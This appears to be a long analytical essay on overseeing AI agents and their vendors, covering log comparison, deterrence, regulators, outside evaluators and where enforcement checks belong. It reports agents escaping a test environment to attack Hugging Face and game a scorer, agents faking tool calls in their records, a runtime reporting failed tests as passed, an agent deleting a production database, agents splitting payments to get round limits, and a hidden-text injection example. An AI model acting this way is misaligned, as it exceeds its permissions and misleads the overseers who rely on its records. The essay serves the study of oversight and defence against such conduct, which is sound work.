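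The comparison should run in both directions. An email that appears only in the gateway's record suggests an omission from the agent's log, while one that appears only in the agent's log suggests a false entry or a failed delivery. Financial auditors do the same when they trace entries from bank statements to a company's books and back.

### How well the comparison works

Dai and colleagues measured the benefit of a second record. They placed one logger between the runtime and the model and another around the programs and files that the agent used. They then used simple rules to compare these logs with the runtime's own record. In a test with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and found no false additions in 84 unaltered records.

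Reading the runtime's record alone worked much worse. In a separate set of 115 altered records, the most reliable of three language models noticed 49% of the changes and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another model noticed 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, noticed 37%.

The researchers also gave a language model the comparison rules and asked it to forge entries that would pass. It succeeded only by copying genuine sentences from elsewhere in the record, and after a one-line correction it failed in all 50 further attempts. They then built a runtime that reported failed software tests to the model as passed. The log of model traffic contained the same false result, so it showed nothing wrong. The second logger had recorded the test program's actual exit code, which revealed the false report in all 11 runs where the test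 failed.

These results come from five coding agents working on tasks of at most seven minutes. The rules also needed adjusting for each record format. In an earlier test that allowed only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, so a company would probably see many false alarms at first.

The loggers must also be independent of the party under suspicion. Dai and colleagues checked their log of model traffic against the model company's stored copies of 708 calls, and every one matched. That is good evidence if the runtime and the model come from different companies. With Claude Code or Codex, the same vendor normally supplies both, so its copy adds little for an overseer who distrusts the vendor.

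For a vendor-hosted agent, the company can't install either logger, but it can use records from its own database and mail server. These cover only actions that reach those systems. If the agent uploads the customer table to a website from the vendor's servers, the company's records show the database read but not the upload. A regulator, or an auditor examining an AI company, usually owns no system that the agent uses and has to rely on the deployer's records. Those are independent of the vendor but not of the deployer, which may also have something to hide.

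A second record usually reveals a leak only after it has happened, but it makes the other methods more useful. For example, a vendor's log of 300 denials can't prove that the 300 planted emails failed to arrive, but the company can check its secret mailbox to find out.

### Which worry each method addresses

| Method | The agent | The user | The vendor's competence | The vendor's good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
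| Signed, chained log with outside witnesses | Good for recorded actions, if the agent can't write to the log | Good for recorded actions, but misses unapproved tools | Weak: a faulty hook may leave no entry | Prevents later changes, but not omissions or false entries |
| Attestation | Detects an altered runtime at launch, but not bad actions | Detects a substituted runtime on an attested machine | Detects the wrong version, but not bugs in the right one | Detects secret substitution, if the hardware is independent and someone has read the code |
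| Planted tests | Good for the kinds of action tested | Good for the kinds of action tested | Good: can find a hook that doesn't fire | Weak if the vendor can recognise the tests |
| Comparison with the overseer's own records | Good for actions that reach the overseer's systems | Good, and can reveal unapproved tools that use those systems | Good: can find actions missing from the log | Good, if the vendor can't alter those records or avoid those systems |

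An overseer who worries only about the agent or careless users can get most of what it needs from a protected log and regular tests. An overseer who doubts the vendor's competence needs tests across many routes and a second record to catch the routes the tests missed.

If the overseer doubts the vendor's good faith, I think it should rely first on its own records, because they don't depend on the vendor's cooperation. Unlike those records, attestation can warn the overseer that the runtime has changed before the new version touches any data. But vendors would have to publish their runtimes and run them on suitable hardware, and a customer can't make them do either.

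## Can outside oversight be credible without the power to block?

A company's mail server can prove that a vendor's runtime sent a forbidden email, but by then the email has gone. If the company can't stop the runtime and the vendor ignores the proof, the evidence may change nothing. A sceptic about outside oversight could turn this worry into an argument:

1. Oversight deters a vendor from cutting corners only if failures are likely to come to light and cost the vendor something when they do.
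2. A party that controls both the evidence and the switch can hide its failures or escape their consequences.
3. The vendor of a hosted agent controls both.
4. Therefore an overseer with no power of enforcement over that vendor is not credible.

### What deterrence needs

The claim about deterrence can be written as an inequality. A vendor that cares only about money has a reason to keep its hook working if

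d × c × L > G

where d is the chance that a failure comes to light, c is the chance that a known failure has consequences, L is the loss those consequences bring, and G is what the vendor gains by neglecting the hook.

Suppose neglect saves the vendor €2 million and the consequences would cost it €20 million. If d and c are both 50%, the expected loss is €5 million, so neglect doesn't pay. If c falls to 10%, the expected loss is only €1 million. Even if detection were then certain, the expected loss would be €2 million, the same as the saving.

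The inequality leaves out the power to block because that power serves a different purpose, which is to stop a particular action before it does harm. An overseer who worries about the agent needs it, since a later fine can't undo a file leak. If the worry is the vendor, the overseer mostly wants to influence decisions that take weeks or months, such as which routes to test and which gaps to leave open, and the prospect of a later penalty can do that.

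Oversight can also help a vendor that doesn't need to be deterred. OpenAI says that outside assessments protect it against "self-confirmation". *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own agents. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI then said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluation group METR had not checked the fixes.

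A customer's own database and mail server keep records, so the premise that the vendor controls all the evidence is only partly true for a customer. It is much closer to true for an auditor or regulator without such systems.

The switch also doesn't give a vendor control over every consequence. Customers can leave, courts can award damages and regulators can impose fines, all without touching the runtime. Each has limits. For example, customers leave only if they learn of the failure and have somewhere better to go, and contracts often cap damages at an amount a large vendor would barely notice. Even so, the researchers who measured Volkswagen's emissions on the road had no power over any car, but their work led to a criminal penalty because a government agency could act on it.

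Outside oversight can be credible without the power to block. The overseer needs evidence that the vendor can't suppress, and either the overseer or another organisation must be able to penalise the vendor for what that evidence reveals.

### Seals and cameras in nuclear plants

For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked that countries don't divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons, but its inspectors can't shut down a reactor or confiscate plutonium. The agency's standard agreement with countries that have renounced nuclear weapons aims to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection".

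Each country declares how much nuclear material its plants hold. Inspectors check the declaration by counting items and measuring samples. They close containers with the agency's own seals and install its cameras, so that anyone who removes material between visits has to break a seal or pass a camera. For many years the standard seal was a metal cap with unique scratches on the inside. Inspectors later cut it off and took it to Vienna, where the agency compared the scratches with its earlier record to check that nobody had substituted a copy.

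The IAEA bases its detection goals on how long a country would need to turn nuclear material into a bomb. For separated plutonium, it aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one weapon, within about a month. For plutonium in spent fuel, which takes more work to use, the goal is three months. If the agency meets these goals, other governments may have time to react before the country has a weapon.

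Seals and cameras are a poor model for controlling an agent, partly because a single email leaves no time to intervene between detection and harm. They are a better model for overseeing a vendor. If a vendor narrowed what its hook covered in March and the gap stayed open until September, a sensor that detected it in April would prevent most of the harm.

A country can always remove the IAEA's equipment, but it can't do so secretly. In December 2002, North Korea broke the seals and disabled the cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, then expelled the inspectors. The IAEA reported the removal within days, and in February 2003 its board referred the matter to the United Nations Security Council. Detection worked almost perfectly, so d in the inequality was close to one, but c was low because the Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until North Korea tested a bomb in October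 2006.

An overseer can own a sensor and still lose access to its recordings, as happened in Iran. From February 2021, Iran let some of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras keep running but withheld the recordings. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The agency later said it could no longer re-establish a full account of Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A customer whose log of agent activity is stored on the vendor's servers is in a similar position, because the vendor can cut off access to the log.

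The sensors also have to be in the right places. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly verified the material that Iraq had declared but didn't detect its secret weapons programme. In response, the IAEA adopted an additional agreement in 1997 that gives it wider access in the countries that accept it. A sensor on an agent's email tool would similarly miss files that the agent uploads by another route.

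Removing a hook would be a weaker signal than breaking an IAEA seal. Countries have few innocent reasons to break a seal without telling the agency, whereas Codex's hooks changed several times within weeks for ordinary reasons. For a removal to be informative, the vendor would have to commit to a list of events its hook covers and announce changes in advance. An unannounced gap would then count as a breach, much as a missing checkpoint would for a log that publishes checkpoints on a fixed schedule.

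### A regulator that could ground the aeroplane

The power to block does not by itself make oversight credible. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has that power, unlike the IAEA. No airliner can enter service in the United States without the FAA's approval, and the agency can ground a whole fleet. Yet it approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

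The FAA delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. US law allows a manufacturer's employees to check designs and test results on the regulator's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. The FAA supervises these employees and can keep particular decisions for itself. Delegation is practical because the manufacturer has far more specialists than the FAA and understands its own aircraft best.

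Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both accidents that sensor gave false readings. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface that controls the nose, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at a time. Key FAA staff did not know about the change.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic, according to a US House of Representatives committee's 2020 final report on the 737 MAX. Certification guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of the test result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had passed it on.

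The FAA could have refused to approve the design, but it lacked the information that might have led it to refuse. A deployer whose policy service receives incomplete events from a vendor's runtime has the same problem.

Better information might not have been enough either. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so. Grounding a fleet is expensive and disruptive, so a regulator may hesitate even when it has reason to act. An overseer whose only option is to switch off every agent in a company could hesitate for the same reason.

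### What OpenAI let outside investigators see

AI companies have no equivalent of the nuclear inspectors, and they largely decide for themselves whether to let outsiders investigate. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company asked outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. It also asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents behaved.

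*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR employees and one from Redwood, examined agents that OpenAI had given a hacking benchmark with some impossible tasks. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how an automated scorer would grade them.

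The investigators also published their terms of access.

| | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about events from 26 June to 13 July | Earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and whether its safeguards had worked |
| Records | The agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning | Direct access to data in OpenAI's infrastructure |
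| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents involved | The internal prototype that accounted for about 95% |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms of the work | Control over other non-public information, which OpenAI could redact |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution after such an incident, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

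The original plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI then invited the team back twice, first to answer questions raised in an early draft about the data and then to fill gaps noted in a second draft. The investigators got six days, interviews with nine OpenAI researchers and a much larger set of transcripts. They couldn't have forced OpenAI to provide any of this, but the company had a reason to fill the gaps, because an outside report that listed serious ones would have been worth less to it.

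To check how complete the final set was, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Checking messages against transcripts was a good test, although OpenAI supplied both records. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls that an agent had faked, so that the record showed one command while another ran. The fakes the team found were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

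The investigators had too little time to read so many long transcripts themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The team found no sign that the agents doing the reading had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

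Wijk and colleagues didn't want to discourage AI companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and agreeing redactions. They stand by their conclusions. The public learned a great deal from the investigation that it would not otherwise have learned, so an overseer without power is better than none. But the investigation covered only the questions that OpenAI had agreed to, and the investigators had reason to consider whether they would be invited again. The Decoder reported that, shortly before the investigation began, METR had called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

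### When the contact is an employee

Outside investigators also depend on company staff to explain what the data means and where to look for more. METR's technical contact at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about a month after METR published its report.

The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It gave no public details. Korbak reported being told, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and responded that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI didn't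 link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood. They fear that the company will use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access, and they ask it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

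Nobody outside the company has enough information to settle the dispute. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while helping an auditor. But the request for clear rules makes sense whichever side is right. If employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator might cost them their jobs, the cautious ones will say less, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. The FAA's oversight was similarly weak because it relied on people whose careers depended on Boeing. Records that an overseer collects with its own sensor don't depend on people whose jobs the company controls.

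### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can use a few OpenAI models and review some of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for further access, and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment beyond computing costs and facilities.

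Transluce can examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about such models. This restriction is especially awkward because the model behind most of the summer's Hugging Face attack was internal-only. However, OpenAI allows the full report to go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about access there. That committee might be able to impose consequences that Transluce can't, although it belongs to the organisation under review.

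Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, which had six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the conditions. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee mentioned that a safety check had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence before publishing this.

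Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

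The episode is evidence about reputational consequences. Public alarm after the attack was probably one reason OpenAI made the promise, but the company then decided for itself what would count as a first step towards keeping it. As announced, the assessments concern OpenAI's models, training and internal monitoring, and none will examine whether the hooks customers use cover every action.

The terms about refusals may be the most valuable. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. These rights work somewhat like the IAEA's seals, because OpenAI can still refuse, but readers will learn that it did.

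### What regulators can demand

A regulator can compel a company to cooperate, whereas an outside evaluator needs the company's invitation. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has the strongest powers. Providers' duties took effect in August 2025, and the power to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

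Under the AI Act, the Office can first require a provider to hand over documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate serious risks from them. The provider must give access, which can extend to source code. If the results raise a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, and it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses information or access risks a fine.

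The two main US state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, rely much more on disclosure. Both apply to large developers of the most advanced models.

| | EU AI Office | California | New York | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can learn | Documents, information and the results of the Office's own tests | A published safety framework, and reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate" |
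| Power over a model | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it | No approval needed before release | No approval needed before release | None |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | None |
| Status in early December 2026 | Enforceable since August | In force since January | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Signed in November |

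For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the EU maximum fine is €300 million, which would outweigh most savings from neglecting a safety measure. California's maximum of $1 million might not, especially if detection is uncertain.

California's law also does more than its small fine suggests, because it requires a developer to follow the framework it has published and bars materially false statements about doing so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under this law. If OpenAI added a commitment on outside access to it, the state could enforce that commitment more easily than a promise Altman made on social media.

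The same law protects certain safety employees who report a serious danger, provided they report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over them or the problem. A private evaluator such as METR isn't on that list. These employees therefore have clearer protection if they go to the attorney general than if they tell an evaluator their employer has invited in.

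None of these laws was written with hooks in mind. The AI Office can restrict or recall models, but a hook is part of the runtime. If one company develops both, as Anthropic does with Claude Code and OpenAI with Codex, the Office can also supervise the finished system. But it can enforce only the duties in the Act, which don't include a general duty to offer customers a working hook. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so an internal prototype like the one in the Hugging Face attack may be outside the Office's reach.

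The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, creates no legal powers. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared alerts could still help deployers, who might otherwise learn of a fault in a vendor's runtime only after it had affected them.

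The promise of outside testing "where appropriate" is weaker, because a company can sign it and later refuse a particular test as inappropriate. The refusal could embarrass the company, but only if the tester is free to disclose it, as Transluce and Apollo are under their agreements with OpenAI.

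## Who should own which part of enforcement?

Regulators and outside evaluators can penalise a vendor for a broken hook, but they work over weeks or months, so someone else has to stop a forbidden email before it is sent. The vendor, the deployer, an independent security company and a public authority each have a claim to some of this work. Because their strengths differ, different parties can own the policy, the decision, the enforcement and the record.

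### The vendor

The vendor's code has the user's request, the conversation and the proposed action in one place. If the vendor also hosts the agent, nobody else can reach the point where the runtime carries out an action.

Anthropic offers the best evidence for letting the vendor decide. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that separates safe actions from risky ones) reviews tool calls in place of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a research firm replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

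An incident inside Anthropic shows why context matters. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt. Access checks on the internal drive couldn't have stopped it, because the second upload went to a different site.

But the experiment compared the classifier with inattentive people, and a customer's fixed rule can do better than either. The insurer's release gate, when it runs, refuses every production release without an approved ticket, whereas a classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous commands lets the rest through. The figures also come from Anthropic. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed a much larger share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic reported for real traffic, particularly because it didn't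 check file edits. Ambiguous tasks are harder than ordinary ones, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

A vendor that makes enforcement decisions also chooses the defaults. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans used auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. The change may have made most users safer, and administrators can turn auto mode off. But companies that had relied on the old default got a different control without choosing it.

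### The deployer

The deployer suffers much of the harm when an agent leaks its data, and it owns the credentials and networks the agent needs. It also has the knowledge to write the rules. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found 1,127 rules that a computer could check. Only 26.4% of the rules contained all the necessary details, while 64.2% required knowledge of the project and 9.4% depended on the current task. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" can't be enforced until somebody specifies which command runs the tests. A vendor can't write such rules for every customer.

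A deployer can add a second source of monitoring to an agent runtime, as OpenAI does even for Codex, its own coding agent. According to OpenAI (2026), a separate tool on employees' machines alerts its security team to unusual activity, and the team then uses Codex's logs to work out what the user and the agent were trying to do.

The main argument against deployer ownership is the upkeep. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a policy covering 24 places where an agent's output could have an effect. The policy required 149 field definitions and 141 tests, and an initial audit still found 18 problems, including missing limits on destinations. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineering manager at Garner Health, a 550-employee company, describes maintaining lists of approved commands as a tedious cycle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto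 mode* describes a similar problem with sandboxes, which need new settings for each new capability.

A deployer that owns the policy also has to stop its own staff from weakening it. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands, many of them broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

### An independent company

A company with agents from five vendors may want one set of rules, enforced by a supplier that doesn't sell any of the agents. The research firm Gartner predicts that enterprises will need independent "guardian agent" layers across all their platforms, according to an article in The Hacker News (2026) contributed by the security company Orchid Security. Traefik, which sells gateway software, argues that enforcement must be independent of the thing it restrains, as a firewall is separate from the application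 it protects.

Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* cites JPMorgan, where an internal risk unit checks AI models independently of the teams that build them. This example supports separating duties inside the deployer at least as well as it supports hiring an outside company.

An outside company can also depend on the platform it checks. Obsidian Security describes an agent that an administrator built in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. An employee without access to Salesforce asks this agent for restricted customer data. The agent uses the administrator's credentials, so its token is valid and a gateway would allow the request. Obsidian's software identifies who made the request and decides to deny it, but the platform's own controls carry out the denial, so the platform still owns the enforcement.

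Moving one policy between platforms is also difficult. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) reports that there is no mature standard for keeping an agent's identity and limits attached as it moves between platforms, and no common format for sending a policy change to all of them. Customers have to build each connection by hand. An independent company can still help by applying one set of rules and comparing records across vendors. It should release its updates gradually, because the CrowdStrike outage showed that one supplier's mistake can stop thousands of customers at once.

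### A public authority

A public authority could require every vendor to provide a working hook, a requirement few customers can impose alone. It could also set minimum rules for dangerous uses, demand records and impose fines. Singapore's principles for AI in banking, another of Forrester's examples, call for independent oversight, audit trails and accountable human decisions, but leave the daily work to the banks.

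It is sensible for regulators not to run the enforcement point themselves. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes pressure on Alphabet's older systems to authorise tens of millions of machine-driven actions per second. No regulator could review actions at that rate, or tell whether a particular partner should receive a particular file. A public authority that ran the enforcement point would also collect sensitive records from every company it supervised, and its mistakes could stop them all.

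Standards move slowly too. The US standards agency began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and by May OpenAI had changed Codex's hooks several times. A rule that requires vendors to test their hooks and announce changes would stay current longer than one that lists the hooks.

### Checking at the resource

The check can also go in the system the agent calls. A bank can refuse a payment, a database can refuse a query and a deployment server can refuse a release, whichever runtime sent the request.

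In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software many car rental businesses use. The database was on Railway, a cloud service. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call Railway's API, which deleted the data immediately. Someone who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

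Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that it had recovered the database and extended the 48-hour window to its API. It also began reassessing what its tokens allow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). A hook might have prevented the deletion if PocketOS had written the right rule and the runtime had reported the call. Railway's fix depends on neither, and it also protects against faulty scripts and careless people. It wouldn't help with a sent email, because nobody can reliably recall one.

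The ticket check that Anthropic recommends for the insurer's production server works the same way. If the hook wrongly allows a release, the server finds no approved ticket for that version and rejects it. The hook is still useful because it can report the problem earlier, but its failure no longer lets an unapproved release into production, as long as every production release goes through the server.

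Valente and Zalewski would apply the idea throughout a company. Their design makes a separate access decision for each action on each resource, whether the request comes through a website, a programming interface or an agent's tool server. Fixed rules set a minimum, and an AI system can require further proof when a request looks risky. In their example, a sales agent tries to open a strategy document. The agent and its user both have valid credentials, but the document has nothing to do with the user's assigned work. Users won't wait long for a decision, so the system has to work out much of the information it needs in advance.

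### Credentials for one task

A resource can't make a good decision if every request arrives with the same all-purpose password. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, proposes credentials that expire with the task and permit only what it requires. His example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night:

1. Before the agent starts, a policy engine combines an approved template with the authority of whoever launched the task. For ten minutes, the agent may read the processor's report and two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a summary to the finance team.
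2. An identity service issues a credential for this task, tied to a key that the runtime holds. A thief who steals only the credential can't use it.
3. The agent requests the report, which the policy classifies as protected. The runtime withholds it from the model until the system has closed the routes to the processor and its support desk.
4. Hidden text in a ledger tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support request. The runtime refuses, because that route is now closed. The network would separately refuse a direct connection.

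Silverlock calls the third step a "Trust Ratchet" because permissions can shrink during a task but can't grow. The ratchet extends the two-state email rule to all the agent's tools and connections. The summary contains only a status and totals, with no free text in which the model could hide account details.

The design still relies on the runtime for important jobs, such as holding the key and withholding the report, so a deployer that uses a vendor's runtime has to trust it with both. But the deployer can issue the credential itself and make its own database reject any request outside the task, so a faulty runtime could misuse only a few permissions for ten minutes.

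Silverlock published the proposal on the blog of Cloudflare, which sells network and computing services that could run such a system. He reports no test of the whole design and acknowledges that broad restrictions will block harmless work.

### Harm that stays within the permissions

Checks at the resource can miss a harmful combination of permitted actions. In Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, an agent limited to $1,000 per transaction makes a $5,000 payment in five parts. Another agent opens 200 customer records one at a time and assembles a database that no employee may export.

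The resource can catch some of these cases if it keeps a history. The bank could allow only one payment per invoice, and the database could count the records each task reads. But in another of Forrester's cases, an agent recommends a supplier to a manager and leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed audit. The manager approves the purchase, and the payment system has no basis for blocking it because the approval is valid. To prevent this, someone has to check the recommendation against other sources.

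Shared agents create a further problem. Suppose Alice and Bob use the same agent, but only Alice may see revenue figures. The database correctly gives the agent the figures when Alice asks, but the agent might later use them to answer Bob. According to Silverlock, no widely deployed system is known to prevent this from start to finish.

The deployer also cannot block an action that stays inside the vendor's service. Once a company has released its customer table from its database to a hosted agent, the agent might save the table in the vendor's long-term memory feature or put it on a page that the vendor lets users share. Only the vendor can block these actions, because neither touches the company's database or mail server. The company can only decide beforehand whether to release the table.

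### What the checks cost

Simple, fixed rules add almost no delay. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.198 milliseconds per decision, so speed alone is a weak reason to leave them to the vendor. Checks that use a language model are much slower. *PolicyGuard* (2026) found that its checker added between 13.0 and 44.8 seconds per task, depending on the model.

AgentBouncer limits its delay to 47 seconds per task by sending its model an average of only 7.8 of about 28,000 operating-system requests. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending the model every request would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task.

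Their experiments also measured how much harmless work each approach disrupted:

| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the control | Coding tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | None | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec, with fixed rules for tool calls | 28.82% | 25.87% | 63.53% |
| Drift, which compares tool calls with a plan | 83.53% | 1.04% | 67.06% |
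| AgentBouncer with its fixed list only | 0% | 13.91% | 8.24% |
| AgentBouncer with its list and a model | 10.59% | 0.25% | 72.94% |

AgentBouncer, using only its fixed list, stopped every attack but also prevented the agent from saving changes to the project. AgentSpec disrupted work mainly because one of its rules blocked every use of Python. Such mistakes aren't unusual. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. Fixed rules work better for actions that a company can define exactly, such as a production release, than for open-ended coding.

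### When blocking helps the agent succeed

A well-chosen block can also improve an agent's work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this on a benchmark where an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The booking tools make some changes that the airline's rules forbid, so an agent can cancel a booking it should have kept and report success. Such silent errors accounted for 78% of the failures.

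The researchers added four short programs, or gates, that compare each proposed change with the booking database and the airline's rules. If a gate rejects the change, the agent gets a reason and can try something else. They ran 50 tasks five times each with GPT-4o mini, a small older model, and the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a repeat with 15 new runs per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

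The gates also made the agent more consistent. The share of tasks it completed correctly in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from tasks where a gate rejected something, as one would expect if the gates caused it.

The results depended heavily on the quality of each gate. The cancellation gate blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly, and produced most of the gain. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42 cases. In a test with five candidate gates, only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate. A company that adds rules without checking them for mistakes could easily make its agent worse.

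The result has other limits. The benchmark counts a forbidden change as a failure, so "success" includes obeying the airline's rules. The researchers wrote the gates and tested them on the same tasks, and they didn't test whether a firmer prompt would have worked as well. The explanations given with each rejection may have contributed to the gain. A more capable model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test. The gates also failed open, which would be a poor choice for high-stakes actions.

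The gates did not help in a second set of tasks, for a retailer, where the success rate fell slightly, from 62.5% to 57.8%. The retailer's tools already refused most forbidden changes, so the gates mostly repeated those checks, and a bug in one gate blocked some valid retries. Reddy and colleagues recommend skipping redundant gates or putting the rule in the tool itself. This supports enforcement at the resource. It also supports having the deployer write the rules, because the useful gate depended on the airline's own policy and records.

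### Taking the planning away

Forrester describes some platforms that seek more control by planning the work themselves. They check the plan against policy, get any approvals and then give the agent one approved step at a time. Forrester objects that this removes the ability that made the agent worth buying and leaves "a glorified function call".

The objection is convincing for work such as debugging, where each step depends on the result of the last. It is weaker for the nightly ledger comparison, whose steps hardly change. A company might willingly give up flexibility there, but it might then question whether it needs an agent.

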